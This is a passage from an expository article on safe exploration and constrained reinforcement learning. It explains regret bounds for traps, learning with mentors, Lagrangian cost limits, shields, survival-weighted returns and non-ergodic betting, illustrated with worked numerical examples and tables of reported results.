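Trial and error is also a poor way to detect a rare fatal risk, partly because every robot that is still working has a perfect record, whatever the risk. A robot would have to survive 299 trips to show with 95% confidence that the crowd destroys fewer than one robot in 100 trips. If the risk is 1%, it has only a 5% chance of surviving that many.

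### Two doors

Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that look the same. Behind one it earns a point per step forever, and behind the other it earns nothing and can never leave. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T if the left door is the good one and pT if the right door is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learner can guarantee an expected regret below half of the most it could earn. Kosoy gives a similar example, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

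Now suppose a rule bans one of the doors and is right with probability q. The learner then earns qT on average, compared with T/2 if it chooses at random. The ban therefore raises the expected return if q is above 1/2 and lowers it if q is below 1/2. A ban chosen without any knowledge of the doors has q = 1/2, so it makes no difference on average.

Banning both doors is safe, but it helps only if the learner has a good enough alternative. If the learner can earn 0.4 points per step by staying in the corridor, the ban lowers its expected return from 0.5T to 0.4T. If it can earn 0.6 points per step there, the ban helps a reckless learner, but a learner that maximises its expected total would stay in the corridor anyway. That learner still has a regret of 0.4T because it never finds the good door.

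Restarts limit the damage without removing it. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* studies a learner that starts again after every episode and doesn't know in advance which actions are fatal. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) proves that for every number of dimensions d, which measures the complexity of the problem, there is a case where any learner's worst expected regret over T episodes of H steps is at least

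(H/4) × min(T, d − 1).

In the example behind the proof, the learner has d − 1 possible first actions, all but one of them fatal. With 10 actions and episodes of 100 steps, the bound is 250 points. A learner that tries the actions one by one in random order loses 450 points on average before it finds the right one. A rule excluding the nine fatal actions would prevent this loss. The loss stops growing once the learner finds the right action, but without restarts its first mistake would lose it all future points.

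### Why trying everything is fatal

Kosoy notes that sufficiently general algorithms with low regret, by the measures that forgive earlier mistakes, eventually enter every trap they encounter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about asymptotically optimal agents, which are agents whose expected future return, in every environment they might be in, approaches the best possible from their current position.

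"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" shows that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. The result assumes that the agent can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and that the real environment doesn't allow near-maximal rewards forever. An incapacitated agent has permanently lost every recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. For an advanced agent in the real world, that would mean losing many ordinary abilities too.

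To prove this, suppose the agent gives up on some course of action after 10 attempts. One of the environments it can't rule out matches everything it has seen, but gives maximal rewards forever after the eleventh attempt. In that environment the agent would never get those rewards, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try everything infinitely often. If one of the things it tries has at least a fixed chance of destroying it each time, it is certain to be destroyed eventually. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

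In a dangerous environment, an agent with an effective survival constraint therefore cannot be asymptotically optimal unless it is incapacitated. An owner loses little by giving up asymptotic optimality, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal under the definition. The theorem also assumes an endless future and doesn't bound how soon the agent will come to harm, so an agent with a limited life may explore rarely enough to survive.

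An agent that weighs the expected gain from exploring against the cost may stop without any ban. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At the start, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second action will never pay and a 25% chance that it pays already. On a scale where earning 1 at every step is worth 1, trying it once is worth

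0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for not trying. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never pay. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so it stops. The only cost of exploring here is a lost half point. If exploring could also destroy the agent, it would have reason to stop sooner.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

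An agent that can't safely learn about danger by trial and error must learn about it from another source, such as its designer. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start with a probability distribution over how the environment might work. They then restrict exploration so that, if someone recalls the agent at a random time, it can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability δ. For a robot helicopter, this means being able to land safely whenever the operator ends the experiment.

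The agent also needs a single return plan that works well across the possibilities it considers. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a place that certainly has a way back, but the agent doesn't know which of two routes it is. Going there is unsafe because any return plan may be the wrong one.

They also show that a list of forbidden states or actions isn't enough to define safety, because the same action can be part of both a safe policy and a fatal one. For example, the danger of the delivery robot's trip through the crowd depends on how many times it goes. For the same reason, setting a safety level for each trip doesn't limit the total risk.

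Deciding whether any policy meets the safety condition is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Their method first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps a return home likely enough. The stricter condition rules out some safe policies, but in their experiments, which included exploring Martian terrain, the method still explored better than standard ones. The constraint improved exploration in these experiments because an agent that gets stuck can't explore any further.

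The method depends on the starting belief. If the belief leaves out a danger, the agent may explore straight into it. The belief also has to connect different places, so that a rover can learn about one slope by observing another. Otherwise it can learn whether a slope is safe only by driving on it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires a different kind of prior knowledge. Its rover starts from a set of points that the designer knows to be safe and explores cautiously outwards.

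### Asking a mentor

A person who knows the environment can also supply the missing knowledge. In the two-door example, asking such a person one question would reduce the regret to zero.

Kosoy's learner can let an advisor act in its place at any step. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action in each state. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true.

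At regular intervals, the learner picks a hypothesis it still finds plausible and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, and the learner takes it. If not, it lets the advisor choose. In effect, the learner follows a survival constraint and learns which actions are allowed by watching the advisor.

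Kosoy proves an upper bound on this method's regret. If the learner's horizon is 16 times as long, the bound on its total regret is only 8 times as large, so the bound per step halves. The number of times it needs the advisor roughly doubles. The learner can become much better than its advisor. An advisor who chose at random among the safe actions would meet both conditions in many problems, but would earn far less than the best policy.

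In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the strong assumption of a finite list of hypotheses and consider an agent that may never see the same situation twice. The agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and it can ask a mentor what they would do. Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

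The agent can succeed if two further conditions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Also, an action the mentor takes in one situation must, in similar situations, be almost as safe as what the mentor would do there. The agent then follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. As the number of steps grows, the agent's added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero.

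For example, suppose that applying the mentor's advice to a different situation raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 10 percentage points per unit of difference. The agent asks for help whenever the nearest relevant example is more than 0.01 units away. Each action that differs from the mentor's then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance, and 50 such actions add at most 5 points.

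The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this method to agents that also want to earn rewards, and proves that their regret per step compared with the mentor goes to zero. But the guarantee takes effect very slowly if it takes many numbers to describe a situation. With n numbers, the limit on the share of steps that need help falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where T is the total number of steps. The table leaves out the constants in the formula, so it shows only the rough scale.

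| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps needing help, over 1 million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent could do better in practice, especially if it started with a collection of examples. But Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also relies on measuring perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to do. And regret doesn't count the mentor's time, which could easily outweigh the gain if the agent asked for help on half of its steps.

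Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that learns from a mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In a simple environment with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

They also compare mentors with supervisors who veto dangerous actions. They think a veto is better if the supervisor can recognise every danger in time, because it interferes less. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one. An agent that explores only by letting a mentor act can benefit from this caution, while a list of bans includes only the dangers its author thought of.

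### Waiting for information

Sometimes a learner can get information just by waiting, without trying anything or asking anyone. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that this gives people a reason to delay irreversible decisions.

Suppose that a landowner can clear a forest now and earn 100, or clear it next year and earn 90. Keeping the forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal probability, and the owner will find out which next year. An owner who ignores the coming information compares 100 for clearing now with 90 for clearing later and an average of 90 for keeping the forest, and so clears it now. If a rule bans clearing for a year, the owner finds out the forest's value first. Half the time it is worth 180 and the owner keeps it, and half the time it is worth nothing and the owner clears it for 90. The expected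 return is

½ × 180 + ½ × 90 = 135.

The ban therefore raises this owner's expected return from 100 to 135. An owner who foresees the information will wait anyway, so the ban changes nothing. If no information comes, the owner earns 90 on average next year whatever they do, so the ban lowers their expected return by 10.

The ban can be worthwhile even if the information might not arrive or might be wrong. If the information arrives with probability q, waiting is worth 90 + 45q, which is more than 100 when q is above 22%. If a forecast always arrives but is sometimes wrong, waiting is better only when the forecast is right more than 61% of the time.

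The length of the ban matters too. A permanent ban would leave both owners with an average of 90, making the owner who ignores the information 10 worse off and the owner who foresees it 45 worse off. A temporary ban works here because it ends when the owner knows enough to decide. It would not help with the two doors, because the learner would know no more when it ended.

The prospect of information can also be a reason to act irreversibly now. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the argument for keeping options open doesn't always hold. Suppose the owner can spend 30 this year on a road into the forest, without which they can't harvest timber next year. Harvesting is equally likely to earn 100 or lose 100. If the owner has to decide without knowing which, harvesting is worth nothing on average, so the road is a waste of money. If the owner will know before deciding, they will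 harvest only when it pays, which is worth 50 on average. The road then has an expected profit of 20, which the owner would miss under a ban on irreversible spending.

A ban can also prevent a landowner from getting the information that waiting is meant to provide. Suppose the first landowner can find out what the forest is worth only by clearing a tenth of it. Clearing that tenth earns 10 now, and the rest earns an average of 121.5 next year, for a total of 131.5. A complete ban for a year leaves the owner with 90. A rule that allowed small trials but banned large clearances would preserve most of the benefit of waiting.

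### Agents that learn which moves they can't undo

An agent might also learn to recognise irreversible moves from experience. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a neural network to predict which of two moments from an agent's past came first. If the agent can move freely between two situations, it will see them in either order, so the network can do no better than chance. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change was probably irreversible. However, an agent that always does things in the same order will make reversible changes look irreversible, so the method needs an agent whose behaviour varies.

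They used these estimates both to penalize irreversible moves and to ban them. They tested the penalty on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck against a wall. With the penalty, a standard learning agent did better and consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set. A complete ban wouldn't suit this game, because the player sometimes has to push a box permanently against a wall to win.

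The ban worked well for balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the return is the number of steps before the pole falls. An agent that chose at random among the moves the ban allowed could keep the pole up seemingly indefinitely. Two standard learning algorithms managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to cross a garden without stepping on the grass. With the ban, it never damaged the grass while learning, but it learned more slowly.

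In both tests of the ban, the network had already learned from the recorded moves of a random agent. That agent dropped the pole after about 20 steps on average and presumably trampled a lot of grass. The later agent avoided irreversible mistakes because the earlier one had made them in a setting where the researchers could start again. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) combines this approach with outside help. Its agent, PAINT, learns to predict when it has reached an irreversible state and then asks for an intervention.

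In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) describe a more recent method that penalises an agent for moves from which it rarely returns, and puts it back in its previous position when a move turns out much worse than expected. They tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, walking along a cliff to a goal and picking up and delivering a passenger by taxi. They also tested each part of the method separately.

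| Agent | Average return, cliff | Average return, taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | −400 | −1,653 |
| Penalty for irreversible moves only | −428 | −1,686 |
| Undo only | −175 | −552 |
| Full method | −180 | −567 |

The undo step accounted for the whole improvement, and the penalty alone made the results slightly worse. Sorstkins and colleagues think the penalty misleads the agent when moves often leave it in the same place or send it back to the start. A fall from the starting square can look reversible because it puts the agent back on that square. The penalty can also discourage good moves, because an agent walking directly to its goal never returns to where it was.

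The gains from undoing are also less impressive than they look. The reported averages are consistent only if the agent loses no points for a move it takes back. In the taxi task, the standard learner made 110 illegal moves per episode and lost 10 points for each. The full method took back 111 moves per episode, so it probably attempted about as many illegal moves as the standard learner and just avoided the penalty. In the cliff task, the full method averaged 183 steps to reach the goal, compared with 181 for the standard learner and 13 for the shortest safe route.

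Neither task contains a real trap, because an agent that falls off the cliff loses 100 points and starts again. The experiment therefore shows the value of undoing heavily penalized mistakes, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. A robot can't use an undo step once it has broken, so it would still need someone to warn it beforehand.

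## Safe reinforcement learning: when constrained agents earn more and when less

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and gradually changes its policy to earn more. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually train agents in a simulator, where traps do no lasting harm. They can compare agents trained with and without a safety limit.

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. As Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, set it out, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step, for example 1 whenever a robot hits an obstacle. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

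maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r is the expected total reward, V_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Both totals may be discounted. Except in the betting games below, "return" in this section means the expected total reward per run.

A constraint can't raise the highest return available, so a constrained agent can earn more than an unconstrained one only if the unconstrained agent fell short of its best policy or was maximising something else. The constraint may have helped by leaving fewer policies to search, preventing runs from ending early, or changing the objective.

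### The multiplier as a price

Most practical methods turn the limit into a price. They train the agent to maximise

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of points the agent loses per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps.

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy.
2. Measure the cost and change λ to max(0, λ + η(V_c − d)), where η is a small step size.

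The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the effect: λ grows while the agent exceeds its cost budget, so unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive.

Suppose the crowd no longer destroys the delivery robot, but the robot bumps into someone on half of its direct trips. It makes 100 trips a day, earning 90 points on each direct trip and 80 on each safe one, and its owner allows an average of 25 bumps a day. The best policy is to take each route half the time, which earns 8,500 points a day. A direct trip earns 10 extra points and causes half a bump on average, so the two routes are equally good when the penalty is 20 points per bump.

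With η = 0.12 and a new policy each day, the penalty per bump rises by 3 points a day and reaches 21 after a week. The robot then switches entirely to the safe route and causes no bumps, so the penalty falls to 18 and the robot goes back to the crowd. From then on it alternates, with 50 bumps one day and none the next. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this "bang-bang" behaviour and proposes a method that avoids it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2026) instead uses a mixture of all the policies from training. For the robot, a mixture of many days' policies comes very close to 25 bumps and 8,500 points a day.

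At the optimum, the multiplier is the limit's shadow price, the rate at which the best return changes as the limit changes. If the owner allows 24 bumps instead of 25, the best return falls by 20 points, to 8,480. If the owner allows 50 or more, the limit no longer matters and the multiplier is zero. The multiplier can't be negative, because tightening a limit only removes policies. If a researcher tightens a limit and the agent's true return rises, training hadn't found the best policy under the looser limit.

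### Averages, probabilities and single runs

A limit on average cost does little to limit the cost of any particular run. For example, robot A might touch nothing in 90% of its runs and hit obstacles 250 times in each of the other 10%, while robot B hits obstacles 20 times in every run. Both would meet a limit of 25 hits per run on average.

| Limit | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 hits on average | Meets it | Meets it |
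| At most a 15% chance of any hit | Meets it | Breaks it |
| At most 25 hits in every run | Breaks it | Meets it |
| No hits at any step | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The limit on the chance of any unsafe step is closest to a survival constraint if a single unsafe step means ruin, but it is hard to train for directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps without discounting. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so limiting the number also limits the chance, but the substitute may be much too strict. A robot that spends 50 steps in an unsafe area in 4% of its runs has only a 4% chance of any violation but averages two unsafe steps per run.

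When a limit applies to every run, one method shows the agent how much of its cost budget is left, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out. Limits on every step have the strongest guarantees. Wachi and colleagues list proofs of safety during training for nearly all the methods they review that use such limits, but none for two well-known methods that limit average cost.

### Blocking unsafe actions

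A shield is a separate program that stops a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build one from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The rule might be that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the agent's choice and replaces it if unsafe.

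Researchers compute the shield by treating the environment as an opponent and finding all the states from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. These states form a viability kernel, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent inside it. The rough model of the environment must include everything the real environment might do. If it also includes dangers that don't exist, the shield blocks harmless actions and may lower the return.

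Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that their shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. One likely reason for any gain is that a shielded agent has fewer plans to search. If an agent chooses one of 10 actions at each of five steps, it has 100,000 possible plans. A shield that blocks half the actions at each step leaves 3,125. Suppose the best safe plan earns 90 points, one unsafe plan earns 100 and all the others earn nothing. The agent tries plans at random and keeps the best one it finds.

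| Number of tries | Expected return with the shield | Expected return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 56 | 6 |
| 500,000 | 90 | 100 |

The shield gives the agent a large lead early on and costs it 10 points in the end.

Replacing an agent's actions can also distort what it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) points out that an agent may not know which actions the shield rejected, and may update its policy as if it had chosen the safe ones itself. If it would take a detour 10% of the time but the shield makes it do so every time, it learns from ten times as many detours as its own policy would produce. The paper's shield is probabilistic, and the agent can account for it as it learns.

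*Recovery RL* (2020) first learns where violations are likely from recorded data, rather than relying on a formal rule. One policy then pursues the task, and another takes over near those areas and steers the agent back to safety. Compared with five earlier safe methods, Recovery RL traded off successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and three times more efficiently on a real robot. These comparisons are between safe methods, so they don't show whether safety raised the return.

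### Ending the run at a violation

A simpler method is to stop counting an agent's rewards once it breaks a limit. The agent then avoids violations because it would lose all its later rewards. This works only if continuing is worth more than stopping, as Martin and colleagues found for agents facing death. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, therefore adds a bonus of 0.5 points at every step and keeps each step's total reward at or above zero.

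Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, make the loss proportional to the violation. When their robot breaks a limit, it loses a share

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

of its reward for that step and of all later rewards, where the ratio can't exceed 1. For limits that the robot should never break, such as those on hitting its knees or body, p is 1. For others, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At p = 0.25, a violation half as large as the recent maximum costs the robot 12.5% of its future rewards.

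They compared four training methods for walking on flat ground, with 2,000 rounds of training and four separate runs of each.

| Training method | Average total reward | Time over a torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every limit at p = 1 | 0 | – |
| Any violation ends all later rewards | 0 | – |
| Penalties for violations | 593 | 8% |
| Graded losses | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strictest methods earned nothing. The robot had to obey more than 60 limits, and a robot that can't yet walk will probably break one almost at once, which stops its rewards before it can learn anything. Graded losses solved this problem because fewer runs lost all their later rewards early in training. The robot that obeyed the limits best had been free to break most of them while it learned. Because all four methods had limits, the experiment doesn't show how much an unconstrained robot would have earned.

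### Weighting rewards by survival

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea into a general theory. At each step, their agent "survives" with probability

α = e^(−kc),

where c is the size of the violation and k sets how much violations matter. The agent maximises its survival-weighted return,

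E[α₀r₀ + γα₀α₁r₁ + γ²α₀α₁α₂r₂ + …],

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. With k = 0.9, a violation of size 1 leaves 41% of the current and later rewards, and two leave 17%.

Adding a constant bonus of b points to the reward at each step increases this objective by b times the agent's probability of surviving to a random future step, apart from a scaling factor. The Lagrange multiplier for a limit on that probability is therefore a bonus for each step survived. If the reward already includes such a bonus, the agent may not need a separate multiplier.

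To test directly how this form of safety affects returns, Milosevic and colleagues compared MPO, a standard algorithm, trained without a limit, with a version of it that maximises the survival-weighted return. They trained both for one million steps on each of eight tasks from Ji, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym of 2019. The first four tasks below involve walking or running with a speed limit, and the others involve steering around a course. The cost limit was 25 per run.

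| Task | Return without limit | Return with survival weighting | Cost without limit | Cost with survival weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,136 | 829 | 254 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,654 | 2,021 | 979 | 1.6 |
| Humanoid | 2,395 | 2,683 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Hopper | 1,643 | 1,293 | 410 | 0.2 |
| CarButton | 26.0 | 15.5 | 250 | 303 |
| PointGoal | 28.0 | 15.6 | 56.5 | 59.6 |
| RacecarCircle | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
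| PointPush | 6.3 | 1.8 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The safer version earned less on seven of the eight tasks, although the difference on RacecarCircle was negligible. Its return fell most on HalfCheetah, because the reward there depends on running fast and the limit restricts speed. On CarButton and PointGoal, the agent lost much of its return and still broke the limit.

The exception was Humanoid, where the return rose by 12%. A run ends early if the humanoid falls, so the gain may have come from fewer falls. The gain may also be chance, because the unconstrained results varied by more than 1,000 points. The unconstrained agent was already well within the limit, so the limit itself added little restriction. A version of MPO with a Lagrange multiplier likewise earned less on seven tasks and slightly more on Humanoid.

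### Gains that depend on the comparison

Constrained agents look much better when they are compared with unconstrained agents that use a different algorithm. On the Ant task, an agent using CPO, a constrained algorithm, earned 1,522 points, about 34 times the 45 points earned by an unconstrained agent using PPO, a standard algorithm. But an unconstrained agent using MPO earned 1,136, so most of the difference between PPO and CPO probably wasn't due to the safety limit.

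AS-SAC, the other survival-weighted algorithm that Milosevic and colleagues tested, earned 2,779 on Ant, more than twice as much as unconstrained MPO. But AS-SAC builds on SAC rather than MPO, so this isn't a fair test of the limit either. Its results on HalfCheetah are a better indication. It earned 8,797 there when violations hardly counted and 2,608 at the normal setting, so respecting the limit reduced its return by about 70%.

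Yu and colleagues report that their constrained agents earned more reward than the human baseline, with a lower safety cost, in several settings of HASARD, a benchmark based on a first-person shooting game. But an agent without the constraint might have earned still more.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that adapt to new tasks without retraining, tested eight fixed penalties for violations. In every environment except CarGoal, at least one of them did not clearly lower the agent's return compared with a penalty of zero. These results suggest that some limits reduce returns only slightly, but they don't show that limits raise returns.

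Benchmarks are also a poor place to look for gains from constraints, because their designers usually make safety and reward conflict. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX so that earning a high reward typically raises the safety cost, and agents must give up some reward to keep that cost within its limit. They trained seven safe algorithms and unconstrained PPO for 500 million steps on eight tasks, and no safe algorithm was best on all of them. Such benchmarks can rank safe algorithms, but they can't show how often safety and reward conflict elsewhere.

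Simulated human walking gives the clearest sign that limits can help an agent search. Milosevic and colleagues trained models with up to 90 muscles to walk with as little effort as possible. Models that only had to keep a minimum speed used more effort than models that also had to respect limits on top speed, joint torque, ground force and the number of active muscles. Removing limits would not normally make the best possible walk take more effort, so training without them had probably failed to find that walk. Milosevic and colleagues suggest that the extra limits steered training in the right direction.

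Without any limits, however, the best policy for these models is to stand or lie still, because that takes the least effort. The minimum speed is therefore part of the definition of the task. When an agent walks better because of such a limit, it does so because the objective has changed.

### Safe because it does nothing

An agent can meet almost any safety limit by giving up on its task, so ranking agents by violations alone would put some useless ones first. Milosevic and colleagues trained AS-SAC at five fixed values of k on CarButton, where a car must reach buttons while avoiding hazards. At k = 0.005, the car earned 11.3 points with a safety cost of 232. At k = 0.1, it earned nothing and had no cost. None of the five values produced a car that was both safe and useful. Another algorithm had no cost on PointGoal, but its return was −0.1.

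Agents easily learn to do nothing, because moving around early in training brings frequent costs and few rewards. To find a policy that is both safe and profitable, an agent would have to accept more costs for a while, which is one reason to tighten limits gradually. Milosevic and colleagues raised k from 0 to 0.9 over the first half of training and found that this improved the balance between return and violations.

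Training an agent only to survive can also fail to improve its survival. In one walking test, a model trained only to maximise its survival probability, ignoring effort, survived no better than one also trained to save effort (68% compared with 69%). The survival-only model's violations were also about a third larger.

### The data needed to meet a limit exactly

An agent needs more data if it must meet a limit exactly than if it may miss it slightly. Wei and colleagues study agents that maximise their average reward per step while keeping another average above a required level. The agents can use a simulator to sample what happens after any action in any state. If both the return and the limit may be off by a small amount ε, the number of samples grows in proportion to

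SA(B + H) / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and B and H measure how long the effects of the starting point last. If the agent must meet the limit exactly, the number grows by a further factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit.

Meeting the strict limit takes roughly 100 times as much data when the margin is 0.1, and 10,000 times as much when it is 0.01. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A narrow margin makes the problem harder because a small estimation error can lead the agent to violate the limit. With the same amount of data and a margin of 0.1, the bound on the lost return is 10 times as large under the strict limit. Even the strict limit covers only an average, so a single run may still go badly.

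### Changing what the agent maximises

A designer can give the agent an objective that makes it cautious instead of forbidding risky actions. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested this on a coin toss that adds 50% to a stake or takes 40% of it. They trained PPO agents for 100,000 games to choose what share of their wealth to stake, then ran each agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds, with a starting wealth of 100.

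| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The ordinary agent lost almost everything in a typical run, with a median that would be expected from a constant stake of about 69%. It was still pursuing expected wealth, the goal its designers gave it. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its average rose to 48,010, more than the logarithmic agent averaged in its 100 runs. The logarithm therefore raised typical wealth, and this gain came entirely from changing the objective.

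The logarithm suits wealth that compounds, but a designer may not know how an agent's returns grow. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate the transformation from a recorded run. For each level of wealth x, they estimate v(x), the average squared size of the next change. They then use

h(x) = ∫ dx / √v(x),

which is Peters and Adamou's ergodicity transformation with √v(x) as the estimated size of the fluctuations. For the coin, this is again the logarithm.

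A cap on stakes could have had a similar effect. An agent that always staked 25% would have a median of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds, well above that of either transformed agent. But setting the cap requires knowing roughly what the best stake is, while the transformation can be learned from a recorded run alone.

Agents with transformed rewards sometimes got stuck at a stake of zero. With the cautious form of an exponential transformation common in risk-sensitive learning, the agent staked nothing every time, which is safe but gives up all the growth.

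Baumann and colleagues also tried the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the equipment between training and testing. It helped slightly when the agent had to balance a pole twice as long as the one it had trained with. When a robot arm had to reach a target using a longer link than in training, only the agent with the transformation succeeded. The tests were small, with five runs each, but they suggest that the method can help outside betting.

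Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, keep the reward unchanged and vary the number of decisions an agent makes per game. In their first game, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should take the risk until the chance of halving reaches 53%, while one that maximises growth should stop at 37%. Agents that made one decision per game switched to the safe action near 53%, but agents that made the same decision repeatedly within a game soon moved towards 37%.

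In the second game, the agent chooses what share of its wealth to stake and then stakes that share in every round, for up to 20 rounds. A win triples the stake and a loss leaves a fifth of it. With more rounds, the agents' stakes moved close to the Kelly fraction, although their reward was still final wealth minus starting wealth.

This is surprising because repetition doesn't change which stake has the highest expected reward. If the chance of winning is 50%, staking everything multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000 over 20 rounds. But 87% of that expected wealth comes from games with at least 18 wins, which happen about once in 5,000 games. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that the agent mostly experiences typical outcomes. It becomes cautious because it rarely encounters in training the jackpots that account for most of the expected reward it is meant to maximize. An agent with far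 more experience of those jackpots might go back to staking everything.

### Fixed training budgets and free restarts

A lead after a fixed amount of training may not last, as the shielding example showed. Results in PointGoal also changed with more training. After one million steps, AS-SAC earned 25.6 points, almost as much as the unconstrained agent, but its cost was 57.6, more than twice the limit. After three million steps, its cost had fallen to 23.3 and its return to 18.1. Its early return was close to the unconstrained agent's because it hadn't yet learned to stay within the limit.

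Comparing methods at the best moment in each training run can also mislead. In the walking experiments, the survival-weighted method produced its most realistic walk on the 90-muscle model after 21 million steps, while an established method took 90 million. Milosevic and colleagues warn that this doesn't show a difference in how much training the methods need. Neither method optimised for realism, so the best walk could appear at any time.

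The other limitation is that an agent that fails in a simulator usually just starts again. Chane-Sane et al. and Milosevic et al. go further and let the simulation continue after a violation, removing only the rewards that count towards training. The agent can therefore keep learning from situations that might have destroyed a real machine. A cost limit of 25 per run also allows many violations, which makes sense for brief speeding but not for ruin.

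Restarting each test run with a working agent can make a ruinous policy look better than a safe one. In test runs of 1,000 steps, the original delivery robot would score higher on average by going through the crowd. The crowd would destroy it in about 63% of the runs, but each new run would begin with a working robot. An owner with only one robot who relied on this test would give up more than three quarters of the return that the safe route earns over 10,000 steps.

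## Whose ruin and whose return: copies, pools, owners and survivors

An owner who can replace a wrecked robot is in much the same position as a researcher who restarts a simulation, except that each restart costs money. Suppose an owner runs a fleet of the delivery robots, and whenever the crowd destroys one, a new robot takes its place at once for C points. On the direct route, each place in the fleet then earns an average of

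(89.1 − 0.01C) / 10

points per time step, compared with 4 on the safe route. The direct route is better for the owner as long as a new robot costs less than 4,910 points.

At a price of 1,000 points, each place in the fleet earns about 79,100 points over 10,000 steps on the direct route, after paying for about 10 new robots, and 40,000 on the safe one. Banning the direct route would keep every robot alive, whereas only about one in 23,000 would last that long in the crowd. But it would also cut the owner's return almost in half. (If the owner has a fixed number of deliveries to make and plenty of time, the ban lowers the return only when a new robot costs less than 910 points.)

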